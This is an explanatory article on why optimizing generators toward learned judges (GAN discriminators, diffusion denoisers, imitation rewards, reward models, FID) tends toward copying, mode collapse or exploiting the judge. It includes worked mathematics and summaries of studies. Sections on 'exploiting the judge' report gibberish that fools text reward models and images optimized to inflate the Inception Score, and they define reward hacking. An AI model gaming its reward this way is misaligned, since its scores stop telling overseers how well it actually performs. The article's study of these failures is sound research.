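# How optimizing toward a learned judge of typicality pushes outputs toward copying

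## Learned judges of typicality and what is claimed about them

A learned judge is a trained model, or a metric built on one, whose scores engineers use to train a generator or to select among its outputs. Many learned judges score typicality, meaning how much an output resembles what a reference distribution usually produces. The reference distribution is whatever the outputs are meant to resemble, such as real photographs, an expert's driving, or the text of a language model before any preference training. Engineers have used judges of typicality to train image generators since 2014, and they also use them in robotics and chatbots. Researchers use them in benchmarks that rank image models.

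A recurring claim about learned judges of typicality is that optimizing hard toward one ends in copies of known examples, or in a few outputs repeated over and over. A commenter in the online discussion *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* wrote that one kind of image generator "'wants' to do nothing but memorize & spit out the original data", but thought that it still learns to make new images along the way, more or less by accident. The outcome in a given system depends on what the judge measures, what it learned from, and the generator's exact objective.

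### Five judges

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the other network, the discriminator, to the police. The discriminator takes in an image x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the generator. The generator then changes so as to raise that estimate for its own images. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

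D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) is how often the reference distribution produces x and p_g(x) is how often the generator does. Suppose that grey cats make up 3% of the photographs and 1% of the generated images, and that nothing else separates the real cats from the generated ones. The best discriminator then gives a grey cat 0.75. If the generator overshoots, so that 9% of its images are grey cats, the score drops to 0.25, though the pictures themselves are no worse than before. A discriminator thus measures typicality relative to the current generator, and its scores move as the generator moves.

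A diffusion model relies on a denoiser, a network trained to estimate the random noise added to a clean image, which amounts to estimating the clean image itself. Given a badly speckled handwritten 7, a good denoiser returns a cleaner 7. The estimate is also an implicit judgement of typicality. According to *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024), the predicted noise is approximately −σ∇log p, where σ is the noise level and p is the probability density of noisy images (probability per unit of image space). Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the image toward higher density. The denoiser never outputs a number for how typical an image is, but an optimizer needs only the direction in which a small change would make the image more typical, and the denoiser provides that.

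In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from records of an expert doing it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the discriminator to this setting. The discriminator receives a state and an action, such as the joint angles of a simulated walking robot and the torques the robot applies next, and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to increase a reward based on that estimate. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives −ln(1 − D) as an example of a reward formula, where D is the estimated probability. The reward is 0.69 when D is 50% and 4.6 when D is 99%, so the agent gets far more for looking unmistakably like the expert than for looking plausible.

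A reward model is a network that scores text. Human raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Further training then shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers. The reward model is the least clear of the five cases because nothing in this procedure directly measures resemblance to a reference. It counts as a judge of typicality only to the extent that raters favour familiar-sounding text, or that the training formula also keeps the language model close to its earlier version.

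The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, scores sets of images, never single ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for comparing image generators. Real and generated images both go through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, which turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. FID compares the mean m and the covariance matrix C of those features (the covariance records how widely each one spreads and which ones rise and fall together):

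FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^½).

With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3 over real photographs, and 10 with a standard deviation of 1 over generated images, the FID is 4. The averages match, but the generated images have only a third of the spread. A lower FID is better. Heusel and colleagues found that the distance rose steadily as they blurred images, added noise, pasted black rectangles over them, or mixed unrelated pictures into a set of faces. They proposed FID for evaluation and did not train on it, but a researcher who keeps whichever model has the lowest FID is still optimizing toward it.

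### Distributions, log-probability and KL divergence

Nobody who trains a real judge has the reference distribution itself, so the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) begins its account of GANs with a finite set of samples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The empirical distribution gives equal probability to each recorded example and none to anything else. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and five tosses give four heads, the empirical distribution gives heads 80%. That error is modest, and more tosses will shrink it. The gap is much larger with photographs, because the empirical distribution of 50,000 photographs gives each of them a probability of 1 in 50,000 and every other photograph a probability of zero. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, describe this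 substitution of spikes at the training images for the real distribution as the basic difficulty in learning a distribution with a GAN.

The log-probability of an output is the logarithm of the probability that a distribution gives it. In base 2, the unit is the bit. For this coin, heads has a log-probability of −0.74 bits and tails −1.32 bits. Values nearer zero mean more probable outputs. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log-probability of a sequence of independent tosses is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual tosses.

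The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(Q‖P) is the average of log Q(x) − log P(x) over outputs x drawn from Q, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. With a fair coin as Q and the 60/40 coin as P, it is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.03 bits. With a two-headed coin as Q, it is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits. Reversing the order makes the divergence for the two-headed coin infinite, because the reference P sometimes produces tails and the two-headed coin never does. An objective built on KL(P‖Q) therefore penalizes a generator heavily for omitting outputs that the reference produces, while one built on KL(Q‖P) tolerates omissions much more and mainly penalizes outputs that the reference would rarely or never produce.

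### Three instructions, one coin

Now suppose each output is a sequence of 100 tosses, and a file holds 1,000 such sequences from the real coin. "Produce typical sequences" could mean any of three things.

- **Draw samples like the reference.** The generator tosses a 60/40 coin afresh each time. About 97% of its sequences will contain between 50 and 70 heads, as *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) notes of this same coin. The chance that a given new sequence is already in the file is roughly 4 in 10²⁶.
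- **Match the finite sample.** The generator picks one of the 1,000 recorded sequences at random. Every output looks perfectly ordinary, and none is new.
- **Find the single highest-scoring output.** If the score is log-probability under the reference, the answer is 100 heads in a row, every time.

All heads is the most probable sequence because heads is the likelier result on each toss, so swapping a tail for a head always makes a sequence more probable. All heads is about 11 million times as probable as any one particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads and only one with 100. Together, the sequences with 60 heads have about an 8% chance of occurring, while all heads would come up about once in 1.5 × 10²² attempts.

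*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) uses the 60/40 coin to introduce the typical set, information theory's term for the sequences people see in practice. A sequence belongs to the set if its negative log-probability per toss is close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average of that quantity and here equals 0.97 bits a toss. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability ends up inside the typical set. All heads, at 0.74 bits a toss, is too probable to belong to it. Log-probability is therefore an imperfect measure of typicality, because a very low value is a fair sign that something is wrong with an output, but a very high value may be one too.

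Theis shows that rewarding closeness to the entropy instead of high probability does little to repair the score. Every sequence of 100 fair coin flips has the same probability, so the typical set contains all of them, and 100 heads in a row passes the test. On this account, both scores fail because they give the probability of the output assuming the reference produced it, whereas judging realism requires the probability that the reference produced it, given the output.

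A further problem with continuous data, such as images, is that "the most probable output" depends on how the data are measured. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution with rate 1, which could describe waiting times and has its highest density at zero. Recording each wait x as e^(−x) instead makes the density flat, so no value is most probable, even though the waits themselves haven't changed.

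People conflate the three instructions partly because one network can be used for all of them. A simple sampler built on the denoiser repeatedly takes a small step toward higher density and adds fresh random noise, and in the long run this produces draws from the distribution the denoiser has learned. Without the fresh noise, the same steps climb to a peak of the density and stay there, which is a search for the highest-scoring output. If the sampler keeps the noise but uses a denoiser that fits its finite training set perfectly, the draws are training images.

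Log-probability can likewise be used in two ways. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes an imitator scored by the log-probability it assigned to the answer a human gave. Training shifts the model's distribution to cover that fixed answer, much as language models learn from text, and a model that scores well on many such answers is worth sampling from. Log-probability can also be used to search for a finished model's most probable output, which varies the answer while the distribution stays fixed. Even with an excellent model, that search can end at the text equivalent of 100 heads.

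### The claim as four premises

Spelled out, the claim that optimization toward a learned judge yields copies or repetition rests on these premises:

1. The judge learned from a finite set of examples.
2. Its top scores lie at those examples, or at the reference distribution's most probable outputs.
3. Optimization is strong enough to reach those top scores.
4. Nothing in the objective or the data rewards novelty.

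If all four premises hold, the generator copies the examples when they get the top scores, and repeats a few of the most probable outputs when those do. But the argument needs all four premises, and each can fail.

Nearly all judges learn from a finite set of examples, but this may not matter in a given case. A very large network can easily fit each of a few thousand photographs individually, but doing so is nearly impossible with a stream of examples that never repeats. Training can also stop before the judge has fitted its data. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that optimizing the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit, and they instead alternated single updates of the discriminator and generator. Some judges also use knowledge from outside the examples at hand. FID, for instance, uses a network trained on other pictures.

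The argument depends most on its premise about where the top scores lie, which is also the easiest premise to doubt. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. The rules "all odd numbers", "all primes between 3 and 19" and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" all fit, but only the last leaves nothing to produce except the known examples. The article also describes an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five of them. The AI needs a rule narrow enough to exclude poison but broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that is not molecularly identical to any of the five. The article rejects an exact list of the known examples as too complicated a rule. A judge whose training favours simple rules may likewise give high scores to many things that were not in its training data. For denoisers, according to *Principles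 and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), some conditions lead to generalization and others to memorization.

A broad rule creates a different problem, since "all odd numbers" also accepts 9⁹⁹⁹. The highest-scoring outputs may then resemble neither the examples nor anything common in the reference. Theis observes that a judge fit for optimization has to anticipate every unrealistic output an optimizer might find, and that a judge's weaknesses often appear only once optimization starts. In a GAN, the highest-scoring outputs also change during training, because a discriminator that keeps pace with the generator will lower the score of any image the generator makes too often.

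Strong optimization is an assumption that may not hold in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution assumes that the networks have enough capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Real generators have limited capacity, and time and money limit their training. Choosing the best of sixteen samples by a judge's score is also much weaker optimization than taking thousands of gradient steps on that score, and a weakly optimized generator may never come close to the outputs that the judge rates highest.

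Imitation learning comes closest to satisfying the premise about novelty by design. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), gives the field's main objective as replicating the expert's behaviour, not discovering new or better strategies. Judges that score one output at a time also tend to satisfy the premise, perhaps without anyone having intended it. Theis calls such metrics memoryless because a generator that returned the same realistic picture a thousand times would get the same good score each time, while a person looking through the pictures would quickly notice the repetition. A score over whole sets can register the missing variety, as FID did in the one-feature example, but a generator that picks its training photographs at random has all the variety of the training set and still produces nothing new. For the premise to fail,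 the objective has to reward outputs that are not already in the training data, for example through a penalty on near-duplicates of training examples or a task reward that no recorded example can earn.

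## How copying, mode collapse and exploiting the judge differ

A generator that picks its training photographs at random and one that keeps returning the same realistic new picture both fail, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A third kind of failure, which the claim about copies and repetition leaves out, is a stream of rubbish that the judge happens to like. The three failures have these definitions:

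- Copying is producing outputs closer to particular training examples than fresh real samples would be.
- Mode collapse is producing outputs that resemble one another more than samples from the reference do, whether or not they match any training example.
- Exploiting the judge is producing outputs that score highly because the judge is wrong about them.

### Four generators

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 different photographs, and the judge scores one picture at a time for realism.

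| Generator | What it returns each time | Self-collision probability | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayer | One of the 1,000 training photographs, all equally likely | 0.001 | Copying |
| Repeater | One of ten realistic new pictures, all equally likely | 0.1 | Mode collapse |
| Nonsense generator | A different meaningless image that the judge rates highly | Near 0 | Exploiting the judge |
| Sampler | A fresh draw from the reference distribution | Same as the reference | None |

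The self-collision probability is the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are identical or nearly identical. For a generator that chooses uniformly among n distinct items, it is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. That gives 0.001 for the replayer and 0.1 for the repeater.

The replayer and the repeater don't exploit the judge. Their pictures are realistic, so even a judge that made no mistakes would give them high scores. Improving the judge therefore helps only with the nonsense generator. Fixing the other two requires changing what the objective rewards.

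The failures can occur together. A generator that always returns the same training photograph both copies and collapses, and one that always returns the same nonsense collapses while exploiting the judge.

### Why copying needs a held-out baseline

Whether an output is close enough to a training item to suggest copying depends on how close new items normally fall. Suppose the items are numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With 1,000 training numbers, a new draw lands about 0.0005 from the nearest one on average. With ten, the average is about 0.05. An output 0.0005 away from a training number is therefore unremarkable with 1,000 training numbers but suspicious with ten. Similarly, almost any new passport photo closely resembles an existing one, but this is much less true of holiday photos.

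A held-out set, meaning real examples from the same source that the model never saw, shows how close new examples normally lie to the training data. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) measures how far a generated item and a held-out item each lie from their nearest training example, and how often the generated item is farther. A figure well below one half indicates copying. The sampler's figure is one half, while the replayer's is zero because its outputs exactly match training examples. The repeater's figure is also about one half if its ten pictures are ordinary ones.

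Averaging over all outputs can hide copying. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a generator that returns a training example 40% of the time and a poor, noisy sample otherwise. The poor samples lie so far from the training set that they offset the copies in the average, and an earlier test did not detect the copying.

Their own definition applies to each training example separately. An output is a copy of example x if it falls in a region centred on x where the generator puts at least λ times as much probability as the reference does, and the reference puts no more than γ. Whoever runs the test chooses λ and γ. Under this definition, the replayer has a copy rate of 1 and the sampler has a rate of 0. Without the comparison to the reference, any output from the sampler that happened to land near a training example would count as a copy.

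This definition covers the hidden 40%, but it can also count mode collapse as copying. The repeater gives each of its new pictures a probability of 0.1. A region centred on the training photograph nearest to one of these pictures, and just large enough to include the picture, would typically hold only about a thousandth of the reference's probability. With λ at 20 and γ at 0.01, all ten would probably count as copies. The distance comparison separates the two failures better in this case.

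### When a high score is a mistake

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, built something very close to the nonsense generator. The Inception Score, which predates FID, uses the same image-classifying network. It is high when the network gives each image a high probability of belonging to one class and the images together cover many of its 1,000 classes. The maximum is 1,000, and real photographs from the network's own validation set score about 63. Barratt and Sharma started from random images, picked a class for each, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the probability the network gave that class. The results scored 986. When they started from a GAN's output instead, the adjusted images scored 900 and looked no more natural than the originals.

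Reward models for text can fail in the same way. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models rate some gibberish above sensible reference answers, though they give random strings of text low scores.

A formal definition also has to exclude judges that were useless from the start. Optimizing a score that is the reverse of what people want makes things worse, but it doesn't exploit a flaw in a good judge. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore require the score to correlate with the true objective across the behaviour of a base policy, which is usually the system before optimization. In their traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a score makes the true objective worse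 than it was under the base policy. This is stricter than the definition of exploiting the judge used for the nonsense generator. A chatbot that gets an undeserved high score from its reward model on one answer out of fifty, and improves on the other forty-nine, exploits the judge in that one answer but may not count as reward hacking.

### The collision ratio

Mode collapse needs a baseline too, because references differ in how much they repeat themselves. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's collision probability by that of the target, which is their word for the reference distribution:

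R = C(model) / C(target).

C is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match or, more generally, their average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is the model's C divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 is over-dispersion, meaning the model's outputs vary more than the target's. Two rolls of a fair die match one time in six, so a chatbot that always answers "four" when asked to roll a die has a ratio of 6.

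Whether the replayer counts as collapsed depends on whether we measure exact matches or graded similarity. Two fresh photographs practically never match exactly, so by that standard even the replayer's self-collision probability of 0.001 is far too high. Suppose instead that we measure graded similarity and that two real photographs have an average similarity of 0.2. The replayer's average is then 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.201. That is only 1.004 times the real average, so the replayer barely collapses by this measure, even though all its outputs are copies. The repeater's average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28, which is 1.4 times the real average.

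Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two collision probabilities can differ:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target‖model),

with the KL divergence in natural-log units (nats). The proof is short. C is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over pairs of responses, so the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the model's pairs and the target's pairs. (Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.) A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. Two independent draws have twice the divergence of one, and the half and the two cancel.

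With the 60/40 coin as the target and a fair coin as the model, the collision probabilities are 0.52 and 0.50, a gap of 0.02. The divergence is about 0.02 nats, so the upper bound on the gap is 0.14. With a two-headed coin as the model, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no information. The bound is also weak for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 5 nats, which gives a bound of 2.2, but the gap can never exceed 1.

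The bound limits the size of the gap but not its direction. Averaged over repeated training runs, the ratio for a single token is

R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2p·b) / C(target),

where p is the list of target probabilities and b is the model's average error on each. Variance and squared bias can only push the ratio up. Suppose the target is a fair coin, and half the runs learn 40% heads while the other half learn 60%. The average is exactly right, yet every run has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can push the other way. A model that has learned a 90/10 coin as 70/30 has a ratio of 0.71, because its errors make the outcomes more even than they should be. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages and found both over-dispersion and collapse.

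### Surveys and code

Skobelev and colleagues gave four small instruction-tuned language models questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a respondent by traits such as age, sex and education and asked for one of the listed answers. The human baseline was the share of pairs of real respondents from the same demographic group who gave the same answer. Relative to this baseline, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers had about one-third to two-thirds of the human variety. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10.

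The researchers then fine-tuned each model on real respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller amounts of data sometimes made the ratio worse. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

The ratio can be 1 even when the model's answers are wrong. For example, it is exactly 1 if 90% of a group favours a policy and 90% of the model's answers oppose it. So it matters that the model's answer distributions also moved closer to the human ones, with the median total variation distance falling from 0.32–0.76 before fine-tuning to 0.06–0.11 after training on all the data.

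Complete programs rarely match exactly, so for code the researchers compared structure. They counted the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's and converted the count into a similarity between 0 and 1. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. After fine-tuning on accepted human solutions, the medians on the same problems lay between 0.92 and 1.00. This evidence is weaker than the survey evidence because the comparison leaves out programs with invalid syntax. Only 13.5% of one Qwen model's programs were valid before fine-tuning.

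These results are evidence against the idea that language models' outputs inevitably become less varied during training. But they apply to training on samples from the target distribution. Preference training aims at a different distribution, and more data won't necessarily close the gap between the two.

### Hard cases

A model that completes "a stitch in time" with "saves nine" reproduces its training text word for word, but nearly any English speaker would do the same. This is not copying, because new human text is just as close to the training set. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched model outputs for strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. Some matches were rare memorized passages and others were common idioms, so they ran the same search on human writing for similar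 tasks. The median human text had no matches, while matching strings made up 7% to 15% of the text from the chatbots of the time. Film reviews by people averaged over 7%, because some of the reviewers had plagiarized.

Another approach is to measure *counterfactual memorization*, which is how much a model's predictions depend on one particular training example. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses this measure to filter out common knowledge. For example, removing one of the thousands of pages that contain a proverb should barely change the model's predictions.

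*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. A model that later produces all 31 digits may have memorized them or done the arithmetic, and we can't tell which from the output alone. Repeating the same answer isn't a sign of failure here either. If the target always gives the right answer, its collision probability is 1, so the ratio of the model's collision probability to the target's cannot exceed 1. A ratio below 1 means the model sometimes gets the answer wrong.

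*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by the kind of variation a user would want. The answer to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should not vary, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. When a user asks how many divisors 196 has, the answer should always be nine, but the working can vary. A similarity measure that suits one of these requests may be wrong for another.

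**A famous painting requested by name.** Someone who asks an image model for "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" wants Hokusai's print, and fresh real images with that caption would mostly show it. Judged against those images, a faithful reproduction is not copying. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) class it as memorization driven by the data rather than by overfitting, and note that comparing the model's fit on training and test data cannot reveal it. Distinctive titles seem to make such reproduction more likely. In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025), the uniqueness of a title correlated most strongly with whether diffusion models recognized the work. A company may still not want its product to reproduce artworks. Fitting the training data better won't help then, because that data is the wrong reference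 for the product.

Suppose 5% of human stories begin "Once upon a time" and all the other openings differ. Two human openings then match 0.25% of the time. If a model uses the phrase in 80% of its stories, two of its openings match at least 64% of the time, which is at least 256 times the human rate. That is severe mode collapse, but a comparison of whole stories would miss it because no two stories are identical. The repetition may also be in the idea rather than the wording. Jain and colleagues found that models asked for a metaphor about time default to rivers. A test of distance to the training set would also count the overused opening as copying, because the model uses a familiar line far more often than people do. If the test is restricted to openings with this phrase, human and model openings are equally close to the training text, so the difference comes entirely from how often the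 model uses the phrase.

A close paraphrase, such as a news story rewritten sentence by sentence, may share no 50-character string with the original. In images, Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that a generator could escape their definition by putting a colour filter over its training pictures, because the results would be far from the originals in pixel distance. Ross and colleagues describe image models that reproduce the layout of a training picture with different colours or textures. Whether any of these counts as copying depends on the distance measure, which has to capture what the paraphrase preserves. Once the measure does that, the held-out baseline still applies. Two reporters who cover the same fire independently will both give the address and the number of injured, so a generated story that shares only those facts is no closer to the original than an independently written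 one would be. A generated story that also has the same anecdotes in the same order is probably closer.

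## Why a perfect match to a finite sample is a copy of it

The strongest support for the premise that a judge's scores are highest at known examples is mathematical. For both GANs and diffusion models, a few lines of algebra show that a generator that fits a finite training set perfectly can only output examples from that set. This result holds at the exact optimum of the training objective, and most of the debate is about how close real networks come to it.

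### The generator's optimum in a GAN

A discriminator trains to maximize the average of log D(x) over training images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. Suppose the data produce an image x with probability a and the generator produces it with probability b. That image contributes a·log D + b·log(1 − D) to the total. Setting the derivative, a/D − b/(1 − D), to zero gives D = a/(a + b), which is the formula p_data/(p_data + p_g) used in the grey-cat example.

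Goodfellow and colleagues then put this discriminator back into the objective to see what the generator is minimizing:

C = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their equal mixture. It is zero when the distributions agree, and its maximum is log 2, reached when they never produce the same image. The generator's optimum is therefore p_g = p_data, where C is −log 4, or about −1.39, and the discriminator returns ½ for every image.

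The proof works for any p_data. In training, the only real images available are the n in the training set, so p_data in these formulas is the empirical distribution, which is therefore also the generator's optimum. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, call this disappointing because the empirical distribution adds nothing to the training data.

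The replayer, which picks one of its 1,000 training photographs at random, reaches the minimum of −1.39. The sampler, which draws fresh photographs from the reference distribution, almost never reproduces a training photograph. The optimal discriminator therefore gives 1 to the training photographs and 0 to everything the sampler makes, so C is 0, the worst possible value. The nonsense generator also gets 0, so with a finite training set and no limits on the discriminator, the objective cannot distinguish it from a perfect sampler.

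A real discriminator is a fairly smooth function, so it cannot single out 1,000 isolated points and reject everything between them. A high score for one photograph also raises the scores of similar ones. Yang and E calculated how much this smoothness protects against copying. They removed the generator network and let the generated distribution change freely, so that only the discriminator's smoothness could help. Their bound on the distance to the true distribution after training for time t on n samples combines an error from unfinished training, which shrinks like 1/√t, with an error from fitting the accidents of the sample, which grows like t/√n. Stopping when t is about n^(1/3) balances the two and leaves an error of order n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

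The empirical distribution is a far worse estimate. With n samples in d dimensions, its error falls no faster than about n^(−1/d), so halving the error for greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels would take roughly 2^1024 times as much data. Yet Yang and E also prove that their simplified GAN converges to the empirical distribution if training never stops, so smoothness only delays copying in their model.

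### The optimal denoiser

To train a denoiser, engineers pick a training image x_i at random, add Gaussian noise of size σ, and adjust the network to reduce the squared distance between its output and x_i. The network receives only the noisy image x, which could have come from any of several training images. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the candidates, each weighted by its probability given x. All training images are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the weights depend only on distance:

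m(x) = Σ w_i x_i, with w_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − x_j‖²/2σ²).

Every output of this denoiser is a weighted average of training images, and the noise level σ determines how even the weights are. For two training images, the ratio of the weights is the exponential of the difference in squared distance divided by 2σ². Halving σ raises that ratio to the fourth power, so a 2-to-1 advantage for the nearer image becomes 16 to 1, then 65,536 to 1 after another halving. At very high noise, the optimal denoiser returns the average of the entire training set (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026, *Beyond Sample Copying*). At very low noise, it returns the nearest training image.

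Sampling starts from pure noise with a large σ and lowers σ gradually. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the rule for a common sampler as

dx/dσ = −(m(x) − x)/σ.

Each time the noise level σ falls by 1%, the picture moves 1% of the way toward the denoiser's current estimate. Once a single training image x_i has nearly all the weight, the estimate stays at x_i. The distance between the picture and x_i then shrinks in proportion to σ and reaches zero when σ does.

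A path could in principle end at a point equally near to two or more training images, rather than at a training image. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that every path ends in one of these two ways, and its simulations strongly suggest that practically no paths end at the points in between. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, ran a sampler with the formula in place of a trained network and got training images back.

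### Two training points

Suppose the training set consists of the numbers −1 and +1, and the noise has size s. The weights are proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2s²) for +1 and exp(−(x + 1)²/2s²) for −1. After expanding the squares and cancelling the common factor, what remains is e^(x/s²) and e^(−x/s²), so

m(x) = (e^(x/s²) − e^(−x/s²)) / (e^(x/s²) + e^(−x/s²)) = tanh(x/s²).

At s = 1, a noisy value of 0.2 gives weights of about 60% on +1 and 40% on −1, so the estimate is 0.20. At s = 0.2, the same value gives an estimate of tanh(5), or about 1.00. The training set contains only these two points, and both are now very unlikely to produce 0.2. But +1 would need noise four standard deviations from its mean, while −1 would need six, so +1 gets nearly all the weight.

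Two numbers give little information about their source. They could easily have come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The right denoiser for that distribution is x/(1 + s²), which turns 0.2 into 0.19 at s = 0.2. The table follows one path of the sampler using the two-point denoiser, and gives the normal distribution's denoiser's estimate at the same positions.

| Noise s | Position x | Estimate from the two points | Estimate from the normal distribution |
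|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The position first moves toward the middle and then toward +1. At s = 0.2 and below, its distance from +1 is 1.3 times the noise.

The direction changes at s = 1. Near zero, tanh(x/s²) is about x/s², so when s is above 1, the estimate lies between x and 0 and the sampler pulls the position inward. When s is below 1, the estimate lies beyond x, and any small offset from the middle grows. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) analyses the same two-point training set and describes this split as the moment when the process selects one sample. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same kind of split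 for two opposite points in any number of dimensions. The exact noise level where the split occurs depends on how the sampler scales the data.

### Why trained networks stop short

The main objection to this argument is that trained diffusion models mostly produce new images. Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a leading design at the time, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. They counted an output as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. With all 50,000 photographs, they found no copies among 10,000 outputs at any stage of training. With only 1,000 photographs and ten times the usual number of passes through them, over 90% of the outputs were copies.

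Image resolution and labels also affected copying. The same network could reproduce about 1,000 photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, and about 8,000 after the researchers shrank them to 8 by 8. Attaching random labels to the 50,000 photographs raised the copying rate from zero to more than 65%. The formula for the optimum suggests why labels have this effect. When a denoiser also receives a label, its optimal output averages only the training images with that label, so labels in effect split a large training set into small ones.

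The optimal model copies its training set, whatever the set's size. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) report that the size does affect how long training takes to get near that optimum. They trained networks of about 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA collection, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals they generated 10,000 faces, measured the FID against held-out faces, and counted copies with the one-third rule.

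The FID reached its lowest value after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and almost 10 million for 32,768. With 128 faces, copying begins at about 38,000 steps by these figures, before the FID reaches its minimum. The two would happen at the same time with about 330 faces.

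Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later when a network was trained on more faces, and not just because the network had processed each one fewer times. They used every training image at every step, so after a given number of steps each network had processed each of its images equally often.

They distinguish three regimes:

- **Memorization.** The training set is small for the network, and the generated images are copies by the time they look good.
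- **Architectural regularization.** The training set is so large that the network lacks the parameters to represent the optimal denoiser for it. It learns something smoother, and copies don't appear however long training lasts.
- **Dynamical regularization.** The network could memorize the training set, but there is a long stretch of training during which its images are both good and new. The stretch grows in proportion to the number of training images.

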